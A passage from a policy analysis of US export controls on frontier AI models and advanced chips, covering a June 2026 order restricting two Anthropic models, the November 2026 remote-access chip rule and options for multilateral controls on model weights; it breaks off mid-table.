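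The Senate version is narrower. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced it in December 2025, mainly to stop companies in China from renting chips they cannot lawfully import. It concerns access through cloud infrastructure, which is too narrowly defined according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS. It might therefore not cover a customer who only asks a model questions. The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. On 25 June, during the dispute over Fable, the advocacy group FDD Action was still urging Congress to pass the legislation in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and it was still pending when Lutnick lifted the controls.

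Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked this power. The bill is fair but not conclusive evidence of that, because legislators sometimes write a bill to settle a doubt about existing law. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator McCormick's office, says only that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address" remote access.

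### The lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court. thezvi thought the company would probably have won if a judge had considered the merits, but that suing would have ended the chance of a settlement. One of its customers, an American litigation software company called Legion LegalTech, sued instead. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* (No. 1:26-cv-02225) in the federal court in Washington on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

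Legion asked the court to set the order aside. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also invoked the protection for "informational materials" in the law behind most US economic sanctions. The first argument was stronger, because the letter did not rely on the sanctions law.

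Spencer Fane, which represented Legion, reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. The court therefore never decided whether remote access is an export or whether § 744.22 can support a worldwide requirement. A future customer would face the same problem, since the department can end a case by lifting an order before a judge rules.

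### Reactions abroad

Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies, according to reports that thezvi collected. The administration refused, and one official said that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical" because the aim was to make the models safe for everyone. The refusal was also awkward for the United States because Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable before its release.

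In India, Kohli (2026) wrote in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* that a model on which companies had built their work had disappeared overnight. Kohli concluded that countries need "sovereign AI", meaning systems that a foreign government cannot switch off. In the Taiwanese technology newspaper DigiTimes, Hsiao (2026) reported a worldwide push for sovereign AI in *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI*, an article on Canada, the European Union and the United States. The order also directly affected business in Canada, where Legion's employees could not use the company's main tool.

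Some Europeans read the order as proof that Washington could turn off their AI at will. In *The Anthropic episode*, the French law professor Christakis argued that it was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally, though it might have been either a legitimate or a disproportionate response to a security problem. He is probably right about the motive, since Americans lost both models too. But European companies that depended on Fable still lost it for 18 days, and American organisations were the first to get Mythos back, on 26 June.

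William Reinsch, who once ran US export administration, sees the episode as part of an old problem. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he argues that strict American controls have repeatedly led buyers to develop or choose foreign alternatives, for example in night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption. Customers can switch AI models faster than they can switch satellites. Alex Stamos, who organised the cybersecurity experts' letter, said that companies were already signing backup contracts with non-American suppliers and installing open-weight models. Backup contracts cost little, though, and signing one does not mean that a company has stopped using American models.

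### A capability control on two named products

Lutnick used an end-use clause to restrict the models because of what they could do, and the licence requirement applied whatever a foreign customer intended to use them for. The June letter required Anthropic to have a licence for its permanent foreign employees and for remote customers, although ECCN 4E091 would not have required one for either.

Unlike a threshold based on training compute, the letter let officials act on evidence about a particular model, however much compute was used to train it. It also let them act at once, whereas BIS would have needed to draft and publish a new list entry. According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

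The order left other developers unable to tell whether their own models would be next. The House members asked Lutnick whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, whether the department had tested them all against the same standard, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable cyber abilities. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a temporary list entry, in the series it had used for geospatial AI software in 2020. Developers could then check their models against its description.

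In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) sees a broader move from controlling weights, code and hardware to controlling who may use a model and for what. The order was only a partial example. Lutnick controlled who could use the models, and the exemptions of 26 June also went to named organisations, but he set no conditions on what anyone could use them for.

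The order also changed what "voluntary" meant in the president's framework. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the framework. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was also responsible for the government's relationship with AI developers as a vice chair of a new White House task force on AI. In October an interviewer asked him whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep these companies in line, and he said they were (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He cited past limits on exporting encryption, and said that Anthropic had come under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull its model back.

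A threat like this can make a developer fix a dangerous weakness quickly. It can also pressure a company to give way in an unrelated dispute, such as the one Anthropic was having with Michael's department. Section 744.22 does not authorise using the threat to win such a dispute. BIS has to find an unacceptable risk involving military intelligence, and a company's refusal to cooperate is not evidence of that risk.

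## The November 2026 rule

The Commerce Department restricted remote use of two AI models in June 2026 by writing to their developer. For advanced chips, BIS instead issued a general interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply such chips to any data centre in the world that gives a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The rule also deleted ECCN 4E091, the control list's only entry for model weights.

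BIS also began to require licences for shipments of advanced chips to five more countries. It tightened the rules for companies that manufacture or package chips for others, which must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise. These companies now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the chip's designer or the designer's ultimate parent company is based.

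### What BIS deleted and what it kept

*Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an article for investors, lists the deletions. BIS removed the entry for weights, its definition of model weights, the foreign direct product rule for weights trained abroad and the red flag for cloud providers that train models for foreign customers. It also removed License Exception AIA, the national chip allocations, the exemption for small chip orders and the system of approved data centres. Finally, it removed the worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, so an Indian or Polish company can generally buy them without a US licence.

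Some of the old framework is still in force:

- **License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM)**, which the AI Diffusion Rule created, lets companies outside Macau and the D:5 countries receive controlled chips and related technology for developing and producing chips.
- **The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips** still applies to every destination. A chip made in Taiwan with American technology is therefore subject to the EAR wherever it goes, although it needs a licence only if some other provision requires one.
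- **The headquarters test for buying chips**, which dates from 2023, still requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country.

BIS also restored its licence requirements for advanced chips bound for several groups of countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

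### How the data-centre control works

The new control, in section 744.24 of the EAR, covers advanced chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. The Malaysian data centre that rents 4,000 H100s to a start-up with a parent company in Hangzhou shows how it works.

**Knowledge.** A supplier needs a licence if it knows, at the time of the transaction, that the chips will go into a data centre that provides the covered companies with computing power above the threshold. As elsewhere in the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that this will happen. Under BIS's general guidance, an exporter who sees no red flags has no duty to investigate. But BIS also says that chip exporters, foundries and data centres must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on direct or indirect ownership.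 A chip seller that relied on the general guidance and never asked who would rent the machines would now be taking a risk.

The licence requirement begins above 12 million aggregate TPP. The start-up's 4,000 H100s total about 63 million, more than five times that. Law firms describe the count differently. Morrison Foerster refers to computing power provided to "companies", which suggests that an operator adds up the computing power it provides to all its customers from Macau and the D:5 countries. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* refers to computing power provided to "an entity", which suggests a separate count for each customer. If ten unrelated Chinese firms rent 100 H100s each, their combined total is 15.8 million, but none comes near the threshold alone. The word "aggregate" fits the first reading better, and a cautious operator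 would follow that reading.

Operators must count data centres together if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose the Malaysian operator supplies a Chinese customer with 400 H100s in Johor and 500 in Singapore. Neither site exceeds the threshold alone, but if they work as one system, their total is 14.2 million TPP and the operator needs a licence. Counting linked sites together closes part of the gap left by the single-site condition in the 2023 executive order. A customer could still rent from two unrelated operators and divide the work itself, and the operators might not know about each other.

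Whether the control applies depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The start-up is in Kuala Lumpur, but its parent is in Hangzhou, so the control applies. It also covers computing power provided indirectly, so the operator cannot avoid the requirement by renting the chips to a Malaysian reseller that it knows is serving the start-up.

If the operator imported its chips for Malaysian banks and later wants to rent them to the start-up, it needs a licence first, even if it had no part in the original export. The May 2025 guidance left it unclear whether renting out chips counted as a transfer, but BIS has now settled the question for rentals above the threshold. The control also applies when a foreign server maker builds the chips into its own product, because BIS ruled out the usual allowance for small amounts of US content.

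BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those used by online shops and social media companies, because it does not see the same security threat in them. A program that ranks videos clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a language model that discusses products with shoppers does. The exemption may also be hard to enforce, because a cluster that ranks videos could train a language model at other times, and cloud operators don't usually inspect their customers' work.

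Officials consider licence applications case by case, with no presumption of approval or denial. This makes remote access easier to license than some physical exports. BIS still presumes denial for exports of the most powerful chips to China, but not when a data centre in Malaysia applies to rent the same chips to a Chinese company.

**Existing services.** Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS says an operator that continues without one will "face future export restrictions". Chips already in transit when the rule took effect could complete the journey within 30 days under certain conditions.

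A company that breaks the rule faces the EAR's ordinary penalties. Huxiu's *美国芯片新规对东南亚数据中心投资的影响* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, puts the maximum civil fine at $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Criminal penalties go up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. For a data-centre operator, losing access to American chips could be worse than the civil fine.

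### What 12 million TPP amounts to

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

By Nvidia's published speeds, it takes only about 330 of the newer B200s to reach the same total.

Dividing TPP by the bit length gives the speed in trillions of operations per second. For 16-bit numbers, the maximum speed of a cluster at the threshold is:

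12,000,000 × 10^12 ÷ 16 = 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second

In a real training run, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% utilisation, the cluster performs 3 × 10^17 operations per second. The time it needs to reach the old threshold for model weights is therefore:

10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or about 10.6 years

With 8-bit numbers the chips run twice as fast, and the time falls to about 5.3 years. No developer would spend that long on one model, so BIS did not set the threshold at the cluster size needed for a training run of 10^26 operations. Finishing such a run in three months at 16-bit precision would take more than 30,000 H100s.

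A cluster of 760 H100s is still useful. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, or 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each. That run would take about five months on 760 similar chips. The cluster could also serve many users. A model with 50 billion active parameters needs about 10^11 operations per token, so even at 10% of its maximum speed the cluster could generate about 750,000 tokens a second, enough for 1,500 answers of 500 tokens each every second.

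BIS says it wants to prevent the use of American chips for "training or running" advanced models, and the number fits that aim. It restricts Chinese companies that operate models abroad, improve them with reinforcement learning or train medium-sized ones, as well as those that want to build a frontier model. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 760 H100s costs about $1.1 million a month, which many well-funded start-ups can afford. With their servers and cooling, the chips need roughly one megawatt, a tenth of the size at which BIS had recommended extra scrutiny in May 2025.

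The control does little against small-scale distillation, because much useful work remains possible below the threshold. A cluster of 76 H100s, a tenth of the threshold, would need less than eight hours to complete one pass through the R1 examples that DeepSeek used to train Qwen-32B, if the examples averaged 5,000 tokens.

The threshold also limits how much computing power a customer can use at once, rather than the total computing it does over time. A Chinese company can rent 700 H100s for two years without the operator needing a licence under § 744.24, but the operator needs one if the company rents 800 for a weekend. This is convenient for operators, who know how many chips they have assigned to a customer but would have to keep records to add up operations over months. It also lets a customer who can wait do far more computing on a smaller cluster than one who needs a large cluster briefly.

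### An end-user test with a capability threshold inside

Although BIS calls § 744.24 an end-use control, the customer's use of the chips does not affect whether the operator needs a licence, except under the recommender exemption. The data centre could train the Kuala Lumpur start-up's shopping assistant without a licence under the May 2025 guidance, but the November rule requires one because of who owns the start-up and how many chips it rents.

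The rule is therefore mainly an end-user control, based on headquarters, but it applies only to chips that meet the performance description in the control list, and only if their combined TPP exceeds 12 million. ECCN 4E091 had the opposite structure. Training compute determined which models were on the list, and the rules then applied according to who would receive them.

In January 2026, BIS had taken a narrower approach to remote access, making customer checks and information about remote users part of the licensing process for some chips bound for China. Those conditions apply only to chips that already need a licence. Section 744.24 makes remote access a reason to require one, even for a data centre in a country that can otherwise import the chips without a licence.

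Operators should find the new tests easier to apply than the May 2025 guidance. They can look up a chip's TPP and ask for a customer's ownership structure, but they can rarely verify what a customer plans to do with a finished model. However, the rule treats a Chinese weather service and a Chinese weapons laboratory alike until officials review the application. A Swiss company that rents 5,000 H100s falls outside § 744.24 unless it is working for a company in one of the covered places. The older clauses on weapons and military intelligence still apply to all rentals, including those too small for the new control.

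The threshold will also become outdated. If better training methods keep halving the compute needed for a given result every eight months, the rate Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, then in two years 760 H100s could do what takes about 6,000 today. BIS could lower the threshold, but computing power is also getting cheaper, so a lower threshold would cover more ordinary businesses. Still, a fixed limit on chips is easier to apply than one on training operations, because officials can tell whether it covers a cluster without asking how anyone trained a model.

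### The Affiliates Rule

BIS had already written a different ownership test. Its Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended the restrictions on Entity List companies and some other restricted parties to foreign companies in which they own at least 50%, directly or indirectly. Stakes held by several restricted owners are added together. In November 2025, during a trade truce with China, BIS suspended the rule until 10 January 2027.

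The two tests would often give different results for the same customer. Suppose a Singapore company has no ultimate parent in China, but two Chinese firms on the Entity List own 30% and 25% of it. Under the Affiliates Rule, the company would face its owners' restrictions, because their shares add up to 55%. Under § 744.24, it could rent any number of chips, because neither its headquarters nor an ultimate parent is in a covered country. Now suppose a Chinese retailer that is not on the Entity List owns all of another Singapore company. The Affiliates Rule does not affect that subsidiary, but § 744.24 limits how much computing power an operator can rent to it without a licence.

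The Affiliates Rule applies to companies that belong to organisations officials have already judged to be a risk, and it can restrict every item subject to the EAR. Exporters must trace shareholdings through several layers, and an exporter that knows of a restricted owner but not the size of its stake must find out or apply for a licence. The headquarters test is easier to use, but it works only if a company's country is a good guide to the danger. A company with no controlling parent can also avoid it by moving its headquarters. BIS's insistence on checking "ownership or control" suggests that officials will be suspicious of such moves, but the licence requirement still depends on where the headquarters is.

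### The five countries

Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the data centre there will use them for. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. According to Huxiu, officials will review applications case by case and consider each country's export controls and its cooperation with BIS.

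Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips, may help to explain the choice of region. Johnson (2026) writes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the company reportedly made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia's chips, some of which may have gone to China. The destination requirement gives officials a chance to stop dealers from smuggling chips out of Singapore, while § 744.24 deals with remote use, where the chips stay there and serve Chinese customers over the internet.

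The requirement does not apply to chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, provided the exporter files monthly reports, the first of which were due on 1 December. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for one. Gayed, who recommends Nvidia's shares in the same article, welcomes this as an advantage for American companies in fast-growing markets. Malaysian operators have reason to see it as discrimination. BIS can defend the exemption on security grounds by arguing that it has more power over a company based in the United States, because it can question the company's managers and restrict its domestic business. The American company still needs a licence under § 744.24 if it rents too much of that capacity to Chinese customers.

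The requirement is much narrower than the January 2025 rule, which put limits on most of the world. It is stricter for Singapore in one respect, because the earlier rule would have let a Singaporean company order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without using the national allocation.

### Arguments over the rule

BIS defends § 744.24 as a "logical extension of existing controls". Those controls required a company in Hangzhou to get a licence to buy advanced American chips for its Malaysian subsidiary, but let the subsidiary rent the same chips from a nearby company without one. The House Select Committee on the CCP supports the change. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, says in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had been exploiting the gap for years. BIS's argument is sound on computing power, since a rented chip trains a model as well as one the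 developer owns. Renting is less dangerous in other ways, because the operator can cut off the customer and the customer cannot remove the hardware.

The administration made the rule in an unusual way. In its press release, BIS (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the work. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". As with the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS put the rule into force before asking for comments. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to respond, and Morrison Foerster suggests that they comment on the threshold and on how to add up linked sites.

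Wiley Rein's main legal criticism is that BIS made "contestable" statements about whether data centres could legally serve Chinese customers before November. BIS's advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 had treated computing services as outside the EAR, and the firm concludes that export controls did not bar such services before the new rule. BIS could answer that the older headquarters test applied to chips "for" Chinese companies, and that this included chips a data centre bought to serve a Chinese customer. That reading is possible, but it is hard to reconcile with telling providers for years that they did not need to ask about a customer's nationality.

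The May 2026 guidance let operators keep using chips they might have received without a required licence. It applies only until further notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026). Those operators must now choose between applying for a licence, which would draw attention to their past purchases, and ending valuable contracts before February.

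BIS has a stronger legal basis for controlling new shipments. Wiley Rein notes that the rule narrows the agency's old position on remote access but does not entirely overturn it. BIS regulates the movement of a chip, which is clearly an item subject to the EAR, and treats remote access as the recipient's use of that chip. It did not need the Remote Access Security Act to do this. The Act would matter more for a data centre that already has its chips and continues an existing service. No chip moves in that case, which may be why BIS threatens such operators with future restrictions instead of saying outright that they will be breaking the law.

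Huxiu expects the rule to raise costs and slow development for Chinese companies that rent chips in South-East Asia. It also expects banks to ask for more protection and reconsider loans to the region's data centres, whose customers include ByteDance and Tencent. ByteDance may be able to keep some of its capacity under the exemption for recommender systems, which its video apps depend on. Other customers could turn to Chinese-made chips, the kind of substitution William Reinsch of CSIS described when he criticised the June order. How many do so will depend on whether Chinese manufacturers can supply enough chips at home and abroad.

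China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after BIS released the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). South-East Asian governments were more accommodating. Huxiu reports that Indonesia promised to enforce the rule, Singapore sought trusted access to the chips, and Malaysia was considering a law requiring data centres to disclose their operators and chip imports. They had reason to cooperate, since BIS had threatened import restrictions and tighter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

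### Exporting model weights now

With ECCN 4E091 gone, US law treats the weights of a frontier model much as it did before January 2025. Unpublished weights from the United States are still subject to the EAR, but they are generally EAR99, however much compute the developer used to train them. The developer must check who will receive the weights and what they will use them for. It must also check the destination, because almost everything subject to the EAR needs a licence for Cuba or North Korea.

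The table shows how the clauses in Part 744 apply to a developer that wants to send a closed model abroad, if the weights are EAR99 and the developer knows the facts in the left-hand column.

| Recipient or use | Licence needed? | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| A bank in Brazil or a retailer in China, for ordinary business | No | None applies |
| A company on the Entity List | Yes, if its entry covers EAR99 items, as many do | § 744.11 |
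| A laboratory in any country, to develop a nerve agent | Yes | § 744.4 |
| Chinese military intelligence | Yes | § 744.22 |
| A Chinese army logistics office that is not on the Entity List | No | § 744.21 covers only specified items for China |
| The Russian army | Yes | § 744.21 |
| A Chinese plant that makes advanced chips, for use in production | Yes | § 744.23 |
| Any recipient named in an is-informed letter to the developer | Yes | The clause cited in the letter |

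The developer does not need a licence based on nationality to let researchers from China or India work with the weights at its office in California. It can also publish the weights, which takes them outside the EAR. Answering a foreign customer's questions through an API is not an export under BIS's advisory opinions, although the June order contradicted those opinions and no court has decided which view is right. A US developer that knowingly runs a model for a foreign weapons programme may still need a licence under § 744.6, even if the weights never leave its computers.

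Weights trained abroad are now largely beyond BIS's control. Under the January 2025 rule, a French company that trained a model in Sweden on American-designed chips would have needed a US licence to sell a copy in Brazil. BIS has deleted the provision that made weights subject to the EAR because of the chips they were trained on. The chips are still subject to the EAR, so the company has to follow US rules if it resells them or rents them to Chinese customers.

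The Commerce Department can quickly change the rules for an individual developer, as it did with Anthropic. For everyone else, the law now restricts the means of training a model more tightly than the trained model itself. If the start-up in Kuala Lumpur wants to train its shopping assistant on 800 rented H100s, the data centre needs a licence because the start-up's parent is in Hangzhou. An American developer could send that parent the weights of a far more capable model without a licence, as long as the developer had no reason to expect a forbidden use.

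## Which kind of control a group of states could adopt together

A buyer who cannot get a model's weights from an American developer may be able to get similar weights from a developer in France or China. A group of states could restrict some of these alternative sources by adopting a common list entry for weights, a common catch-all clause, or a mixture of the two. They would have to agree on these controls while the usual forum for such agreements is partly blocked.

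### Coordination since 2022

The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates controls on dual-use technology, so it would be the natural place to agree on a common control-list entry. But its 42 members decide by consensus, so any of them, including Russia, can block a proposal. The plenary meets once a year, and adding a technology to the list can take up to three years, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*. SIPRI notes that even an agreed entry is only politically binding.

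Russia has used its veto to block updates to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. Less contentious changes still pass. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports new wording for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, but does not mention AI. The other members cannot expel Russia, because the Arrangement has no expulsion procedure and Russia would have a vote. Russia also obstructs new members, according to a Montenegrin government document quoted in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) reports that China may apply too, but it would need the consent of every member, including the United States and Japan.

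Governments responded by putting the blocked items on their own lists. Japan had already acted alone on chip-making equipment in 2023. In 2024 France, Britain, Canada and several others added quantum computers and advanced semiconductor technology, and the United States followed in September. A BIS licence exception let exporters send certain technologies without a licence to countries with equivalent controls. CSIS counted 24 technologies and 11 countries under the exception (nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia), though not every country qualified for every technology.

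Because goods move freely between EU member states, separate national lists let an exporter move an item from a country that controlled it to one that did not, and ship it from there. In 2024 EU ministers agreed to work on bringing the controls blocked by Russia into EU law, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU pursuing new law to adopt Wassenaar controls vetoed by Russia* (2024). The European Commission then added to the common EU list items that member states supported but the regimes had not agreed unanimously. The update took effect on 15 November 2025, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, and covers items including quantum computers, chip-making equipment and machines that synthesise peptides. *European Commission revises dual use list* (Akritidis, 2025) reports that Britain scheduled matching regulations for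 December.

A group of states can therefore agree on a list without Russia. But governments had already proposed and discussed these items within Wassenaar, according to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, an advantage that model weights lack. Even so, the EU's list came more than 21 months after France's national list. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a compute threshold would be out of date by a factor of about six after that long, and by a factor of more than 20 after the three years that Wassenaar can take.

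SIPRI notes that Russia has never belonged to the Australia Group, an existing regime that covers materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons, so Russia has no veto there. The Group might be a suitable forum for controlling a specialised model that designs pathogens, but general-purpose models raise too many other concerns for the Group to cover.

### Model weights on other countries' lists

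No state other than the United States appears to have put a specific list entry for model weights into force. The published summaries of the EU's 2025 update and Wassenaar's latest changes include no such entry. China has come closest. In Announcement No. 48 (2026), issued on 16 October 2026, its Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires permission.

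The draft would restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Caixin (2026), a Chinese business magazine. A ministry spokesperson quoted by the state news agency Xinhua (2026) said that installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as a technology export, but offering it there through an API, a website or an app would not. Installing a model abroad means sending its weights there, so the draft would control weights in practice.

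Size is only one of the draft's tests. China would ban exports of technology for AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities. It would also ban exports of the core technology in models trained on sensitive national data and in AI agents that serve national defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The last two bans would mainly protect China's secrets, whereas the ban on malicious code is meant to prevent misuse. States that share a list would have to agree which of these aims it serves.

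China also treats open-weight models differently from the United States. Models already published would be outside the catalogue. A developer releasing a new model would get an automatic licence more or less on filing, and the filing would give officials notice that the model is about to become public. BIS gets no such notice because published files are outside its jurisdiction.

The consultation closed on 15 November. Until the ministries finish the catalogue, exporters must register a transfer in advance and state its recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. The ministry can extend this duty to other cases by notice, much as BIS can with an is-informed letter. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, have completed the registration, according to a state-affiliated account quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

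The Chinese and American thresholds would select different models. The hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters and 50 trillion training tokens was above the American threshold of 10^26 operations, but it has a fifth of the parameters in the Chinese one. Now take a mixture-of-experts model with 2.5 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens:

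6 × (50 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^24

If the ministry counts all the parameters, this model needs permission in China, although its training compute is only 6% of the American threshold. So two governments can both claim to control the most advanced models, yet control few or none of the same ones.

### The two designs compared

The table compares a shared list entry, modelled on the American one of January 2025, with a shared catch-all clause. Both cover transfers of closed weights out of the group.

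| Point | List entry based on compute | Catch-all clause |
|---|---|---|
| What the group must define | The threshold, the operations that count and any exemptions | The forbidden uses and users, and the countries covered |
| What the exporter must know | The model's training compute | The customer's plans, or the contents of a government notice |
| What a partner government can check | The operation count and the licences issued | Notices and refusals that others share, but not sales that nobody questioned |
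| Open publication | Exempt in the American version | Exempt in the United States, unclear in the EU |
| Remote access | Outside the entry, because the weights do not move | Outside the clause, unless it also covers services |
| Ageing | Out of date within a year or two | Slow, because no technical measure is involved |
| Official discretion | Mostly over whether to grant a licence | Also over whether the exporter needs one |
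| Evenness between states | High, if all adopt the same text and exemptions | Low, because each state judges customers for itself |

The best argument for a common list is that it gives exporters equal obligations. Developers in Lyon and Osaka would count operations in the same way, and neither would win a customer because its government had read a clause more loosely. Governments could also check on one another by asking for a model's size, the amount of training data and the hours its chips ran, figures that have to be consistent, if they doubted that the model was below the threshold. A developer could work out from its own records whether it needed a licence, whereas Anthropic had no such way of predicting the order it received in June 2026.

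All of this depends on the threshold, and a common entry at 10^26 would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026. The ministry in Beijing has promised to remove technologies from its catalogue once they are no longer advanced, according to a statement carried by the news site ifeng (2026). A single ministry can do that when it likes, but a group that decides by consensus has to negotiate each change, and a member whose own developer would benefit has a reason to delay or hurry it.

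A threshold of 10^26 would also affect members very unequally at first, because all the developers with models publicly estimated to exceed it are American. For Norway or Japan, the entry would matter mainly when a domestic cloud company wanted to pass on weights it had received from the United States.

States could build a shared catch-all clause on existing law in the EU, Britain and the United States, and on the statement on unlisted items that Wassenaar's members agreed in 2003. Catch-all clauses set no technical threshold, so they apply equally to a huge model and to a small one distilled from it. Governments could begin without new legislation by agreeing that when one of them warns a developer about a customer, the others will warn their own developers. CSIS reports that in April 2024 Japan's trade ministry proposed strengthening its catch-all controls for conventional weapons and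 setting out clearer red flags. The ministry also wanted to cooperate with countries outside the export control regimes, such as Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines.

But the existing clauses differ in what they cover. A developer that wanted to send unlisted weights to a Chinese army logistics office would need a licence in Britain if the government had informed it of the military use. It probably would not need one under the EU's military clause, and it would not need one under the American clause. To harmonise the clauses, the group would have to decide whether to treat China as an embargoed country, and CSIS says European governments are wary of controls that explicitly target China.

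Catch-all clauses also depend on somebody recognising the danger in time, which matters more for weights than for machines. If officials discover that a milling machine has gone to a missile factory, they can still stop spare parts and software updates, whereas a customer with a copy of the weights needs nothing more from the developer.

Neither design would stop a developer from publishing its weights or letting a foreign army query its model over the internet. China's draft and the American entry of January 2025 both left remote access unrestricted, so neither is a precedent for a group that wanted to restrict it. Section 744.24, the American control on data centres, does treat remote service as a trigger, but a data centre operator can count the chips it assigns to a customer, whereas officials would learn very little about whether a model's answers were dangerous by counting them.

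### A cloud company with a military customer

Suppose the hypothetical model with 1.2 × 10^26 training operations belongs to a developer in Lyon, and France is a member of the group. The developer licenses the weights to a cloud company in Singapore, which is outside the group. The company will run the model for 300 customers, including the army of Myanmar, a country under an EU arms embargo. The army wants the model to help mechanics diagnose faults in armoured vehicles. It will send questions to Singapore and never receive the weights.

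Under a compute-based list entry, the developer applies for a licence because training its model took more than 10^26 operations. It doesn't need to know about the army. French officials can ask the cloud company who its customers are and refuse the licence, or grant it on condition that the army gets no access. They may find the problem before the weights leave France, but only if the company answers truthfully or they have intelligence of their own. If the group copied the exemption in the January 2025 rule and the cloud company had its headquarters in Tokyo, the developer could send the weights to a secure data centre in Singapore without applying, and officials might never ask about the customers.

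Under an **EU-style catch-all**, the developer must apply for a licence only if French officials inform it of a forbidden use. If it already knows of one, it must notify them and wait for their decision. Suppose it knows about the army. The weights are going to Singapore, which is not under an embargo, and only the model's answers will reach Myanmar. Officials would have to argue that Myanmar is the real destination, or that the clause covers a service supplied from a third country. Both arguments are doubtful under the present wording. Officials would also have to show that diagnosing faults counts as a military end use, which Article 4 defines mainly in terms of parts and equipment. If the developer doesn't know about the army, it can send the weights without breaking any rule.

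The group could adopt a hybrid control, using compute to decide which transfers must be reported and purpose to decide which need a licence. Before sending out the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a developer would have to notify its government and attach a signed statement from the recipient naming any military or intelligence customers. The developer would need a licence only if the statement, or the government's own information, pointed to a forbidden use or user. The purpose test would also apply to smaller models and would expressly cover customers who use a model remotely. The recipient would have to promise to ask permission before taking on another military or intelligence customer.

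In this case the developer notifies the French authorities, the statement names the army, and officials decide whether to grant a licence. They then tell the other members, so that the cloud company cannot get a similar model from a Dutch developer instead. The table shows how the result changes if the facts are slightly different.

| Facts | List entry at 10^26 | EU-style catch-all | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
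| As described | Licence needed | Doubtful, even if the developer knows about the army | Notification, then a licence because of the army |
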